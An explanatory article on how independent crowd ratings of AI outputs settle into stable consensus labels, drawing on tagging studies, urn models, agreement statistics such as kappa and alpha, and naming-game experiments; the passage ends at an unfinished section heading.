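# How uncoordinated crowd ratings of AI outputs become stable consensus labels

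## What is being rated, and what counts as a settled label?

Chatbots, image generators and other AI systems produce far more text and pictures than their makers can check, and nobody can write down in advance what every good or safe output looks like. Developers and researchers therefore ask raters, usually people but sometimes other AI models, to judge outputs. A rater records each judgment as a word, a category, a click, or a choice between two answers. An aggregation method, which may be as simple as counting votes, then combines many judgments into one consensus label for an output, or into a ranking of several outputs or systems.

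Most of these raters never meet. Some do paid tasks alone at home, and others press a button in the middle of a chat. Their combined rating can still be so stable that another thousand ratings would hardly change it. A stable rating isn't necessarily trustworthy, though. That depends on what the raters saw, who they were, and whether the question had a right answer.

### Four kinds of rating

A tag is a word or short phrase that the rater chooses freely. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a web tool on which ordinary users test an image generator for harmful or biased results. Users who find such a result write a short report and tag it with a type of harm and an affected group. They can pick both tags from menus or create their own. Forty-five people used the tool for three weeks.

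Safety work more often relies on fixed categories. In *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), twelve raters labeled conversations for an NVIDIA safety dataset as "Safe", "Needs Caution" or one or more named hazards, such as violence or harassment. Each conversation received at least three ratings. Raters who found no fitting hazard could choose "Other" and describe the problem in their own words. The researchers later grouped those descriptions into nine extra categories, so the new categories came from the researchers' editing rather than from raters converging on the same terms.

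Other projects ask raters to judge the degree of harm. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study led from Google DeepMind, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues paid 637 people to rate AI-generated images on a five-point scale from "Not at all harmful" to "Completely harmful", with an "Unsure" option. *PluriHarms* (2026) used a scale from 0 to 100 and found more disagreement over prompts of moderate to high harm. DICES-990, a set of 990 conversations described in *SimBench* (2025), uses a simpler format. Its 173 raters, in the United States and India, answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" when asked whether a chatbot's last reply was unsafe for any reason. The middle options are a problem later because someone has to decide how to count them. Ghosh and colleagues leave that choice to whoever builds the filter, who can block everything marked "Needs Caution" or let it through.

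Users of a product give thumbs up and thumbs down, and the company that runs the product collects them. These ratings are easy to collect but very patchy. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. The researchers counted every message without a heart as a zero, so nearly all the "negative ratings" in their data are messages nobody rated. Whether users click also depends on the point in the conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that they tend to skip the button when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and to press it at the end of a conversation, amid the thank-yous and good-nights.

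In the last format, the rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Companies pay trained raters to do this, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions side-by-side choices by ordinary users in its tests of new models. On Arena, a public website, anyone can vote between two unnamed AI models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names only after the vote, and votes cast with the names showing do not count towards the official ranking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people can often compare two responses when they would struggle to write an ideal one.

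These ratings have three main uses. Developers use pairwise choices to train a reward model, whose scores for outputs then guide the training of another model. Han and colleagues trained three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts, and weighted their scores against each other. Developers also use ratings to train safety filters, which block dangerous requests or replies. Ghosh and colleagues took majority votes on "safe" or "unsafe", some from people and some from AI raters, and trained a small language model to reproduce them. Sites such as Arena use ratings to rank whole systems with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns wins and losses into scores.

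### How uncoordinated is "uncoordinated"?

Ratings are uncoordinated when raters give them without discussion or central agreement. Raters can still be influenced a good deal, and it helps to distinguish three degrees of influence.

Isolated raters don't see each other's ratings. The paid raters in the DeepMind study and Arena's voters are nearly isolated in this sense. Isolation makes each rating a separate piece of evidence, though raters can still lean the same way because they grew up with the same newspapers or read the same instructions. Ghosh and colleagues report about 74% agreement among their twelve raters, who worked from common guidelines and received regular feedback from the research team. The guidelines presumably account for some of that agreement.

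Exposed raters see what earlier raters chose. Users of *WeAudit* can open a panel showing which harms and groups others have reported, with the "most explored" and "underexplored" tags highlighted. Deng and colleagues built the panel to direct users towards neglected harms. A site that listed the most popular tags first would probably encourage imitation, where a rater picks a tag because others picked it. Imitation makes a count weaker evidence of agreement, because if forty-nine of fifty raters copied the first, their ratings contain only one independent judgment.

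Paired raters influence each other directly. Both see the same output, each enters a tag, and both learn whether their tags matched before they move on to new partners. They don't argue for their tags or see the group as a whole, but they have a reason to keep a tag that matched and to try another when it didn't.

Labels that raters settle by discussion fall outside the definition. For *TWGuard* (2026), a safety filter adapted to local language use, at least two people labelled each sample independently, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed on one answer. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about AI harms, followed the same order but also reported how far its two raters had agreed before they talked. Only the first-round ratings in such projects are uncoordinated, and a reader who sees only the final labels cannot tell how much argument went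 into them.

### Four things "settled" can mean

In an invented case, a man who takes a daily blood-pressure tablet asks a chatbot whether he can use a common painkiller for a sore back. The reply recommends an ordinary dose for a few days without considering the tablet. Raters working separately then mark the reply safe or unsafe. One in five raters takes a similar tablet or looks after someone who does. Of these raters, 70% mark the reply unsafe, compared with 10% of the others.

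| Ratings so far | Safe | Unsafe | "Unsafe" among raters who know the tablet | "Unsafe" among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 4 |
| 50 | 39 | 11 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 40 |
| 500 | 390 | 110 | 70 of 100 | 40 of 400 |

The majority of raters choose "safe" in every row, but the result becomes more stable as the number of raters grows, meaning that further ratings or a fresh sample would be more likely to leave it nearly unchanged. With five raters, a new random sample of five would have an "unsafe" majority about one time in thirteen. With fifty, that chance is below one in ten thousand. With 500, the share of "safe" votes is 78%, give or take four points, and only a different crowd would overturn the majority.

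Two people picked at random from this crowd give the same answer about 66% of the time, however many people vote, so a label can be very stable even though the raters disagree. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), human raters graded AI answers from 0 to 4. Single grades agreed only moderately, at 0.571 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Averaging cancelled much of the variation between individual raters, so the averages of whole panels had a reliability of 0.802, which is roughly the correlation to expect between one panel's averages and those of a new panel of the same size.

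Adding more ratings cannot cancel the dissent in the table, because that dissent isn't random. Among raters who know the tablet, seven in ten object, whether there are 50 ratings or 500. With five ratings, only one rater comes from this group, and that rater's objection looks like a misclick. More ratings make the pattern visible to anyone who breaks the votes down by group, but the consensus label is "safe" at every sample size.

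Real data contain splits like this. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), people rated an AI-generated image for the phrase "A person with schizophrenia". Young Latino men, and South Asian men from two age groups, gave it a 1 ("mostly not harmful") on a scale up to 4. Raters from six other groups, including young Black men and young Latina women, gave it a 4. With about one person per group, ratings of a single image can't establish what any group thinks, but they do illustrate how much disagreement an average can hide.

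A label can be correct or incorrect only when there is a fact to check it against. If the painkiller does interact dangerously with the man's tablet, the reply is unsafe for him, so the 110 dissenters are right and the 390 are wrong, even though the majority verdict is very stable. Collecting more votes would not help settle the question, but a pharmacist could do so with a reference book.

Suppose instead that there is no interaction, and that the raters are divided over whether a chatbot should suggest a dose at all without sending the user to a doctor. No reference book answers that question. The most we can ask is that the label be representative, meaning that it matches what the relevant population would answer. Someone then has to decide which population is relevant. If raters who know the tablet made up more than two-thirds of the crowd, the majority in this example would change to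 "unsafe", and people who take such tablets are arguably the right ones to ask. Practitioners at the companies told Deng and colleagues that they have no ground truth to check users' harm reports against, and that an outlying report may be an important signal, especially when it comes from a marginalised group.

Labels are sometimes unstable too. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people re-rate prompts from an existing safety dataset, and 27.5% of those prompts received the opposite safe-or-unsafe label. The study deliberately used borderline prompts that a strong safety filter had misclassified. The share for the whole dataset is therefore probably much lower, but borderline prompts are where a filter most needs dependable labels.

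### Agreement beyond chance

Papers report agreement more readily than the other three properties because anyone can compute it from the ratings alone. Raw percentage agreement is misleading when one answer dominates, as "safe" usually does.

Suppose 90 of 100 chatbot replies are safe. Ana reads every reply and marks the ten unsafe ones, while Ben marks them all "safe" without reading any. Their ratings match on 90 replies, which looks like good agreement.

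Cohen's kappa, a measure for two raters, corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement that two people would reach by chance if each kept to their own habits:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Ana says "safe" 90% of the time and Ben 100%, so by chance both would say "safe" on 0.90 × 1.00 = 90% of replies and "unsafe" on 0.10 × 0 = 0%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.90, the same as observed agreement, and kappa is 0 / 0.10 = 0. Two careful raters who each flag ten replies, five of them the same, also agree on 90 of the 100. But their chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so their kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

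Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea but is calculated from disagreement. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement. Ana and Ben's ratings give an alpha of about −0.05. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that crowd projects favour alpha because it works with any number of raters, with skipped items, and with ordered scales, where a 2 against a 3 should count as a smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 4.

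Both measures can come out very low for raters who are doing fine, which is a well-known weakness. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked labels on records of AI systems at work, and nearly all the labels were correct. The experts agreed 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was 0.067. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* examined a range of scenarios and found that the effect becomes evident once the more common answer exceeds about 60% of cases, as it will in most safety data. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a case where kappa is negative despite high observed agreement.

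Some researchers respond by adding Gwet's AC1, a measure that estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when one answer dominates. On one yes-or-no question in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, where raters said "yes" 11.8% of the time, kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846. *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports kappas as low as 0.000, in subsets where one rater gave the same answer every time, and relies on AC1 and raw agreement to argue that its raters were reliable. They may well have been, but AC1 for Ana and Ben is 0.89 even though Ben read nothing, so a high AC1 can't rule out the chance agreement that kappa was meant to detect.

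*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of AI raters, reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha for this reason. For safety labels, a count of how often raters agree on the rare answer would also help. Ana and Ben agree on none of the ten replies that either of them flagged, while the two careful raters agree on five of their fifteen.

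## Why do freely chosen tags settle on a few dominant words?

Raters who choose their own words might tag the same generated image "racist", "stereotype" or "creepy". Yet the free taggers that researchers have studied most closely began using the same words fairly soon, though nothing required them to. They were saving web pages on Delicious, a bookmarking site of the 2000s, rather than judging AI outputs. Users could attach any words they liked to a saved page, and everyone else could see those words.

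In June 2005, Golder and Huberman collected all 19,422 bookmarks of 212 popular pages for *The Structure of Collaborative Tagging Systems*. Usually, after a page's first hundred or so bookmarks, each tag's share of all the tags on the page hardly changed. One bookmark can carry several tags, so a hundred bookmarks means a few hundred tags. One page reached its stable pattern at least 100 days before its burst of popularity, so a page didn't have to be famous for this to happen.

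Each tag's share of the total levels off partly because every new tag is a smaller fraction of a growing total, as *Semantic Stability in Social Tagging Streams* (Wagner, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2013) points out. That doesn't explain why a few words took most of the uses on Delicious. If people had picked at random from a fixed list, every word would have ended up with about the same share. The users were hardly trying to agree, since many tags, such as "toread" and "mystuff", made sense only to the person who wrote them, and Golder and Huberman conclude that people tagged mainly for their own benefit.

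Halpin, Robu and Shepherd (2007), in *The Complex Dynamics of Collaborative Tagging*, followed this up with a study of 500 popular pages, each tagged by about 2,000 people. They ranked the 25 most used tags on each page and compared the ranked counts from month to month using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The divergence dropped close to zero, often within a few months, and with few exceptions stayed there. Tag counts also fell with rank at nearly the same rate on every page, roughly as rank to the power −1.22, and the exponent had a standard deviation of 0.03 between pages. At that rate, the second most used tag has 43% as many uses as the first, and the tenth has 6%.

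Less popular pages, which had 286 taggers on average, showed a different pattern. Their slopes averaged −3.9 with a standard deviation of 4.63, which Halpin and colleagues describe as little more than noise. This seems to conflict with the idea that a hundred bookmarks are enough, but the two studies measured different things. The shares of a page's leading words can probably hold steady while the words near rank 25, with a handful of uses each, keep changing rank.

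The proportions of tags settle even though people keep adding new words. *Emergence of Consensus and Shared Vocabularies in Collaborative Tagging Systems* (Robu, Halpin and Shepherd, 2009), a longer version of the work, reports that the number of different tags on a page kept growing while the top 25 tags' share of all uses levelled off.

### An urn that can settle anywhere

Golder and Huberman offered two explanations, imitation and shared knowledge. Delicious made imitation easy by showing people the most common tags for a page as they saved it. To show what imitation alone can do, Golder and Huberman used the Pólya urn, a 1923 model originally designed to describe the spread of disease.

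An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another ball of the same colour. Each colour stands for a tag, and each draw stands for a user who copies the tag of a randomly chosen earlier user.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. Suppose it is red, so the urn now holds two red balls and one blue. Red's share, and its chance of being drawn next, is 67%. If the second draw is blue anyway, the urn holds two of each. If the third is red, red has three of the five balls, or 60%. The chance of this exact sequence is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, or 1/12.

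Two other runs end with three red balls and two blue. Red-red-blue has a chance of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, and blue-red-red has a chance of 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4. All three runs therefore have a chance of 1/12, so the total chance of ending with three reds is 1/4. Ending with four reds takes three red draws in a row, which has a chance of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4. By symmetry, the chances of ending with two reds and with one red are also 1/4 each. After three draws, every possible number of red balls from one to four is equally likely.

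*The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn* (Mailler, 2023) shows that the pattern holds for any number of draws. Each order of *n* draws with *j* reds has probability *j*!(*n* − *j*)!/(*n* + 1)!, and there are *n*!/(*j*!(*n* − *j*)!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives the probability of drawing *j* reds, which is 1/(*n* + 1) whatever *j* is.

In the long run, red's share always settles at a value that is uniformly random between 0 and 1. It settles because each extra ball changes the share less than the one before, and because the share has no average tendency to rise or fall. If red has 60% of the balls, the next ball is red 60% of the time, which on average leaves the share at 60%. If an urn has 60 red balls and 40 blue, red's final share will be within about five percentage points of 60% two times in three. With 600 red and 400 blue, that margin shrinks to about one and a half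 points.

Suppose that "racist" and "stereotype" describe an image equally well and that every rater copies an earlier tag. "Stereotype" might settle at 85% on one website and at 20% on an identical website with the same image and the same sort of people. Anyone who saw only one of the sites would find a clear favourite that stayed stable over the next thousand tags. But the percentage would depend only on which word got ahead early, so stability alone is no evidence about the thing that people are tagging.

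### New words and fading memory

The urn model doesn't allow for new words, but the Yule–Simon process does. The statistician Udny Yule used this process to model how biological genera grow, and Herbert Simon later used it for the words in a text. At each step, a user invents a new tag with probability *p*. Otherwise the user copies a tag already on the page, and a tag with twice as many uses is twice as likely to be copied.

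Halpin and colleagues illustrate the idea with a page about music. The first user has nothing to copy and writes "piano". The second invents "music", the third copies "piano", and the fourth invents "digital". "Piano" now makes up half the tags, so the next user who copies a tag has a 50% chance of copying "piano" and a 25% chance each of copying "music" or "digital".

In the long run, this produces a power law. The share of tags with frequency *x* is proportional to *x* raised to the power −(1 + 1/(1 − *p*)). If one tag in ten is new (*p* = 0.1), the power is about −2.11, so tags with 10 uses are about 4.3 times as common as tags with 20. If half the tags are new (*p* = 0.5), the power is −3 and popular tags are much scarcer.

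Copying in proportion to popularity doesn't fully explain which tags dominate, because it favours older tags. Halpin and colleagues point out that the oldest tags on a page aren't always the most popular, since a later tag may describe something the earlier ones missed. They proposed a model that combines popularity with a tag's "information value", meaning how well it narrows a search. A tag like "website", which fits every page, has an information value of zero.

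A numerical problem bothered Cattuto, Loreto and Pietronero, in *Collaborative Tagging and Semiotic Dynamics*. If we rank the tags in a Yule–Simon process, their counts fall as rank to the power −(1 − *p*), which can never be steeper than −1. Their own data from Delicious were steeper. They had collected every tag that people used alongside a chosen word, such as "blog", which is a different thing from the tags on one page. (For "blog" alone this came to 124,171 tags, 10,617 of them different.)

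Their remedy was to make memory fade, so that users copy recent tags more readily than old ones. A user still invents a word with probability *p*, but the chance of copying the tag from *x* steps back is now proportional to 1/(*x* + τ), where a larger τ makes memory fade more slowly. The model matched the data closely with τ at about 100 for "blog" and 20 for "ajax", a name for a set of web programming techniques. With τ at 20, a tag from one step back is nearly fifty times as likely to be copied as one from a thousand steps back, and with τ at 100 it is about eleven times as likely. Cattuto and colleagues interpret τ as a measure of how broad a topic is, since a general word like "blog" appears alongside more tags of roughly equal standing.

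A close fit doesn't show that users behave this way. The model doesn't explain why anyone would choose a word on its merits, and Cattuto and colleagues didn't test it on the tags of individual pages.

### What shared knowledge adds

People who have never seen each other's tags may still pick the same word because it's the obvious one. Golder and Huberman saw signs of this on Delicious. The site displayed only a few of the most common tags, yet the shares of the less common tags it didn't display settled too. The tag a user typed first also tended to be the most popular one for that page. Golder and Huberman connect this with psychologists' work on "basic level" words. When asked to name a picture of a beagle, most people quickly say "dog" rather than "animal" or "beagle".

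Klaas Dellschaft and Steffen Staab modeled tagging as a mix of imitation and shared knowledge. With some fixed probability, a simulated user copies an earlier tag. Otherwise, the user draws a word from a list that represents what people interested in the topic already know, in which some words are much more common than others. In *The Epistemic Dynamic Model*, Dellschaft (2012) took these word frequencies from the text of tagged web pages. He concludes that shared knowledge produces the general shape of the tag frequency profile, which suggested tags then modify. Wagner and colleagues report that the model matched real pages best when users imitated between 60% and 90% of the time. Shared knowledge can therefore set the overall shape even when most individual choices are copies.

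An invented example shows why the mix of copying and independent judgment matters. Suppose 80% of raters would tag an image "stereotype" on their own and 20% would tag it "offensive". The first ten raters come from one online forum and all write "offensive". Ordinary raters then arrive one at a time. The table gives the average share of "stereotype" tags if these later raters never copy, copy a random earlier tag 70% of the time, or always copy.

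| Tags so far | Never copy | Copy 70% of the time | Always copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 72% | 40% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 60% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 70% | 0% |

If everyone copies, the forum's word stays dominant forever. If even some raters use their own judgment, the share approaches 80% wherever it started. This is an instance of a general result that Mailler describes: an urn settles on one fixed mixture, whatever balls it started with, if drawing any colour can eventually lead to adding every other colour.

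But the share can take many tags to reach its final value. With 70% copying, halving the remaining gap takes ten times as many tags. Between the 1,000th and 1,100th tags, the share moves by little more than half a point. Most people would call that stable, but the share is still twenty points short of what these raters actually think.

### What happens when nobody shows the tags

On Delicious, imitation and shared knowledge operated together, so no amount of data from the site could separate their effects. Halpin and colleagues had also noticed that, on almost every page, tag counts dropped more sharply between the seventh and tenth places than the overall slope predicted. Perhaps people don't type more than a certain number of tags, or the site's suggestions were raising the counts of the top few tags. Robu and colleagues said they couldn't decide between such explanations without a control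 group. In a short research note, Halpin writes that imitation was originally suspected.

*The Role of Tag Suggestions in Folksonomies* (Bollen and Halpin, 2009) compared people who saw suggested tags with a control group who saw none. Bollen and Halpin asked 300 people to tag 11 websites, chosen from those tagged "lifestyle" on Delicious to avoid technical material that participants might not understand. They randomly assigned participants to see either the seven most popular Delicious tags for each site before they started or no tags. Seventy-eight people tagged nothing, which left 222, or roughly 110 in each group. These participants produced 7,250 tags, about three per person per site in both groups.

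| | Seven suggestions shown | No suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Average power-law exponent | 2.07 | 2.18 |
| Largest gap between data and fitted curve (smaller means a closer fit) | 0.072 | 0.031 |
| Share of the seven Delicious tags that reached the top seven places | 80.5% | 51.9% |
| Share of the seven Delicious tags that reached the top ten places | 88.3% | 61.0% |
| Share of all tags applied that matched one of the seven | 57% | 35% |

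A power law appeared both with and without suggestions, and the difference between the exponents wasn't statistically significant. The fit was closer without suggestions. Bollen and Halpin explain that suggestions "compress" the profile, so the top words are used more and the tail of rare words is shorter. This is consistent with the idea that the odd drop after the seventh place came from the Delicious interface.

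The result undermines the common assumption that a power law is a sign of imitation. With an exponent of 2.18, the Yule–Simon formula implies that people copied about 85% of the time, but these participants had nobody to copy.

Bollen and Halpin conclude that background knowledge is a much stronger influence than imitation. Their evidence supports this for the shape of the profile, but suggestions made a large difference to which words ended up on top. Without suggestions, participants put between three and four of the seven Delicious tags into their own top seven, which is a lot for a separate group of people. With suggestions, the number rose to between five and six. So for a typical site, about two of the seven dominant words were there because participants had seen them suggested. Another measure in the paper corrects for the matches people would have made anyway. On that measure, participants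 took up suggestions at a rate of 0.36, where 1 would mean that they used only suggested tags.

Bollen and Halpin's experiment probably understates how much imitation can affect tagging on a live site. Its seven suggestions were fixed in advance, so one participant's choice never changed what the next one saw. On Delicious, users' choices did change what later users saw, so a tag with an early lead could attract more users.

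Dellschaft's model predicts that recommending popular tags makes taggers agree more, but in his user experiment, these recommendations made the tags a poorer guide to which web pages people considered similar. If everyone accepts the same general words, different pages end up with the same description. Recommending a user's own earlier tags made the tags a better guide to similarity.

### Sites that display earlier tags settle sooner

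Wagner and colleagues compared three real sites that differed in what users could see. Delicious suggested tags. LibraryThing, where people tag books, made no suggestions but displayed the tags others had already given. On Twitter, users could sort other users into lists they named themselves, and the list titles, such as "scientists", served as tags. Imitation was possible but unlikely on Twitter, because users chose a title before adding people to the list and had to check a person's profile to see which other lists that person was on.

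For each site, they took 100 heavily tagged items and 100 moderately tagged ones, and tracked how much the ranking of each item's tags changed as new tags came in. Their score runs from 0, when the earlier and later rankings share no tags, to 1, when they are identical. The top ten places carry 86% of the weight. They call rankings that score above 0.7 highly stable and those below 0.4 unstable.

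Tag rankings settled on all three sites, after fewer than 1,000 tags per item on Delicious and LibraryThing and after more on Twitter. Twitter's rankings ended up slightly less stable, though after 1,000 tags 90% of its heavily tagged users had stability scores above 0.5. Wagner and colleagues also counted the words in tweets sent to particular users. The rankings of those words settled about as fast as the Twitter tags, which suggests that ordinary regularities of language account for much of the stability when people tag without seeing each other's choices.

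This was a comparison of existing sites, so differences other than the display of tags could explain the gap. Labelling a person is different from labelling a book, and choosing the tag before the object may also matter. Still, the results are in line with Bollen and Halpin's experiment, which randomized who saw suggestions, in that both show a crowd can converge without seeing earlier tags.

Wagner and colleagues then simulated the process to vary imitation by itself. In each run, simulated users copied an earlier tag with a set probability and otherwise relied on background knowledge, drawing a word according to how common it is on Wikipedia. The simulation generated 100 streams of tags for each setting. A mixture of 70% imitation and 30% background knowledge settled fastest and reached the highest scores, between 0.7 and 0.8. Background knowledge alone was slightly slower and passed 0.6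 after about 1,000 tags. With imitation alone, more than 90% of the streams still scored below about 0.1 after several thousand tags.

The last figure seems to contradict the Pólya urn, in which pure imitation always settles, but the way the score works appears to explain the difference. Simulated users who only copy never add a new word, so, as Wagner and colleagues say, no ranked list can form. On their version of the score, an item tagged only with one repeated word gets just 0.1, even though its mix of tags never changes. The streams of pure copies failed because they had no ranking, not because their tags kept shifting.

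Wagner and colleagues suggest that designers who want stability could encourage imitation in about 70% of cases, for example by showing earlier tags. In their simulation, the ranking stabilized soonest with this 70/30 mixture. But in the invented forum example, which used the same split, copying slowed the crowd's progress towards its own considered view. A site that wants a tidy vocabulary may accept that delay, but someone who wants to know what raters think of an output should not.

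### Tags on AI outputs

None of these studies involved AI outputs, so applying their findings to AI outputs is inference. The effect of shared language should carry over best, because that language comes from the people tagging rather than the web page. If raters see an image generator draw every nurse as a woman, many will probably use "sexist" or "stereotype" without prompting, as Bollen and Halpin's participants came up with half of the popular tags unaided.

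Tags on AI outputs probably won't settle as quickly as tags on Delicious did. Hundreds or thousands of people tagged a popular page on Delicious, but only a handful may tag a single chatbot reply or generated image. Deng and colleagues' tool had too few users for any one image to collect tags from a hundred people. Tags on single outputs are likely to look like the noisy profiles that Halpin and colleagues found on less popular pages. Pooling the tags from many outputs of one system would give larger counts, and a vocabulary of harms might settle across those outputs long before the tags on any single image did.

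Differences in spelling and grammar will hide some of the agreement. Golder and Huberman note that "cat" and "cats", or "tv" and "television", count as different tags unless the software merges them. Raters who all object to the same thing would likewise split their votes among "racist", "racism" and "racial bias". Part of the consensus therefore comes from an editor, because whoever merges the tags also decides which one ranks first.

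Experts may also use different words from everyone else. A dog expert says "beagle" where others say "dog", and a specialist rating AI outputs would probably write "representational harm" where most people write "racist". Because more people use general words, a mixed crowd will tend to settle on them, and the specialist's more exact term will sit far down the list. The term won't disappear, since rare tags can persist beside popular ones without disturbing them, but a summary that shows only the top few words will leave it out.

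Anyone who collects such tags can use Bollen and Halpin's design to check how far imitation is responsible, without much extra work. They would show earlier tags to a random half of the raters, hide them from the rest, and compare the top words. Words that lead in both halves have some support from shared knowledge, while words that lead only among raters who saw earlier tags probably owe their position to the display. If a site shows earlier tags to everyone, its operators could at least ask each rater for a word of their own first and record it separately.

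Even when a tag vocabulary rests on shared knowledge, it stays stable only until that knowledge changes. Golder and Huberman describe a page where "ajax" took a share of the tags after the name came into use. The programming techniques it referred to already existed, but people now applied the word to pages that earlier users had tagged without it.

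## Would a different crowd settle on the same categories?

Bollen and Halpin's control group came up with about half of Delicious's popular tags unaided, which suggests that separate crowds partly agree. A stricter test starts many isolated crowds from scratch and compares the words they end up with.

Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021), in *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, ran such a test with 1,480 native English speakers living in the United States, recruited from an online job site. They played a "Grouping Game" based on a series of 1,500 unfamiliar shapes, each slightly different from the next. The series had no natural boundaries, so any categories had to come from the players.

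In each round, the software put players into random pairs and showed both partners the same three shapes. One partner, the speaker, saw one shape highlighted and had 30 seconds to type a label of up to six characters. The other partner, the hearer, tried to pick out the highlighted shape from the label alone. A correct pick earned each partner 10 cents, and a wrong one cost each a cent. Nobody saw the same shape twice, so players who reused a label were putting different shapes into one category. They didn't know how large their group was, and they saw only their current partner's responses.

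Eighty pairs played together throughout, and there were 15 groups at each of four sizes: 6, 8, 24 and 50 people. Everyone played at least 100 rounds. The players invented nearly 5,000 labels in total, but each group typically ended up with three to five successful ones.

Separate pairs shared only 6% of their labels, while groups of 24 shared 35% and groups of 50 shared 50%. These percentages are based on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of words two vocabularies share by the total number of distinct words across the two. For example, two groups with three words each would score 50% if they had two words in common. Extra rounds entrenched the differences between pairs instead of reducing them.

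*Why Independent Cultures Think Alike When It Comes to Categories*, the Annenberg School for Communication's account of the study, describes the large groups' systems as "nearly identical". That is too strong for vocabularies that overlap by half. A statistical test found no significant difference in where the groups of 50 divided up the shapes, but a test on 15 groups could miss a real difference.

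### Why large groups repeat each other

A few labels, such as "crab" and "bunny", occurred to many players independently, but most occurred to hardly anyone. Guilbeault and colleagues argue that once 25% of the group comes up with a label independently, it has the critical mass to spread. Players then see the label so often that using it becomes the best way to match a partner.

Suppose 35% of people would call a certain shape "crab" at first sight, and thirteen other words would each occur to 5%. In a pair, one player is half the group, so any word that either player thinks of has critical mass. In 42% of pairs, neither player thinks of "crab". These pairs build their vocabulary from rarer words, which will probably differ from pair to pair.

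In a group of 50, a word needs 13 people to reach a quarter. "Crab" reaches that share about 93% of the time, while any particular rare word has less than a one-in-a-million chance. A large group contains more odd suggestions than a pair, but it also filters them out more reliably, much as a large poll is less likely than a small one to put the wrong candidate ahead.

Players in pairs often tried the popular labels too, but these regularly failed to catch on, which suggests that "crab" didn't win simply because it was the best description. But a word that fits a shape well will also occur to more people, so the main experiment couldn't fully separate a label's appeal from its popularity.

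### A minority that agrees in advance

To separate the two, Guilbeault and colleagues ran six more games with 24 players each. In each game, about nine players (37%) were confederates told to spread a set of rare labels. They wrote "sumo" for the shapes that earlier players had usually called "crab". Real players suggested "crab" in every game, but all six groups settled on "sumo", and they also adopted the confederates' labels for the rest of the series.

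So a larger crowd makes the result more repeatable, but an organised minority can still determine it. Either can make crowds agree, so you can't tell from the agreement alone which one caused it. The six games with confederates shared 58% of their labels, compared with 35% for ordinary groups of 24, because the same minority vocabulary won each time. Someone who saw only the final vocabularies would have thought the games with confederates were more reliable.

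The experiment doesn't show that 25% would have been enough, since the confederates were well above that share. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) collects other estimates of the critical mass. Theoretical models give 10% to 40%, and laboratory games with people support 25%. Observations outside the laboratory range from 0.3% for some changes in language and behaviour to 30–40% for gender conventions in company leadership. The threshold evidently depends on the setting, so a site guarding against vote manipulation can't assume that a group below 25% is harmless.

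Who meets whom also matters. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, paid people 50 cents for giving a pictured face the same name as a partner and fined them 25 cents for a mismatch. When anyone could meet anyone, every group settled on a single name, including groups of 48 and one group of 96. Groups of 24 did so within 22 rounds. When each player could meet only the same four neighbours, no name took over. The leading name had about a third of the players on average, and clusters of neighbours kept rival names. A rating community divided into separate forums might likewise keep several vocabularies, each stable within its own forum.

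### When people are paid to match

Players in these games lost money if their partner didn't understand or match them, so a player who privately thought "crab" was the better word still had a reason to type "sumo" once most partners used it. Most raters of AI outputs are much less coordinated. They never learn what anyone else chose, so they don't have this reason to adopt the majority's choice.

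Raters who never interact can still produce repeatable results. In the example above, "crab" would be the most common first guess in virtually every crowd of 50 such raters. But a researcher could still find the other 65% of first guesses in the data. Matching games remove much of that variety as the players adapt to one another.

Guilbeault and Centola later used the same approach to study how people decide whether images should stay on Facebook. According to Reissman's university news release, *Working in Groups Can Help Republicans and Democrats Agree*, 620 people with content moderation experience judged pictures of bullying, domestic violence, armed conflict and terrorism. Some worked alone. Others played in groups of 50, where a speaker gave one of three images a violation tag or "Do Not Remove" and a hearer tried to identify the image from the tag. A correct match again earned money.

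People who worked alone reached only 38% agreement about which images should stay. Each of the eight groups reached near-perfect agreement, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 23 percentage points. People in groups also reported less emotional stress.

*Content Moderation*, the Network Dynamics Group's summary of the project, presents this as a way to develop "reliable and unbiased categories". The agreement figures support "reliable" but not "unbiased". The payments rewarded tags that a partner could decode, whether or not the tags were right. In the release, Centola says interaction can improve accuracy as well as agreement, but its figures measure only agreement. A group could agree almost perfectly on a policy that few of its members would have chosen alone, as the "sumo" players did on a word.

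The benefit may also shrink when people can tell each other's politics. Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* that overt political signalling limits what groups gain from working together.

### When raters see a running total

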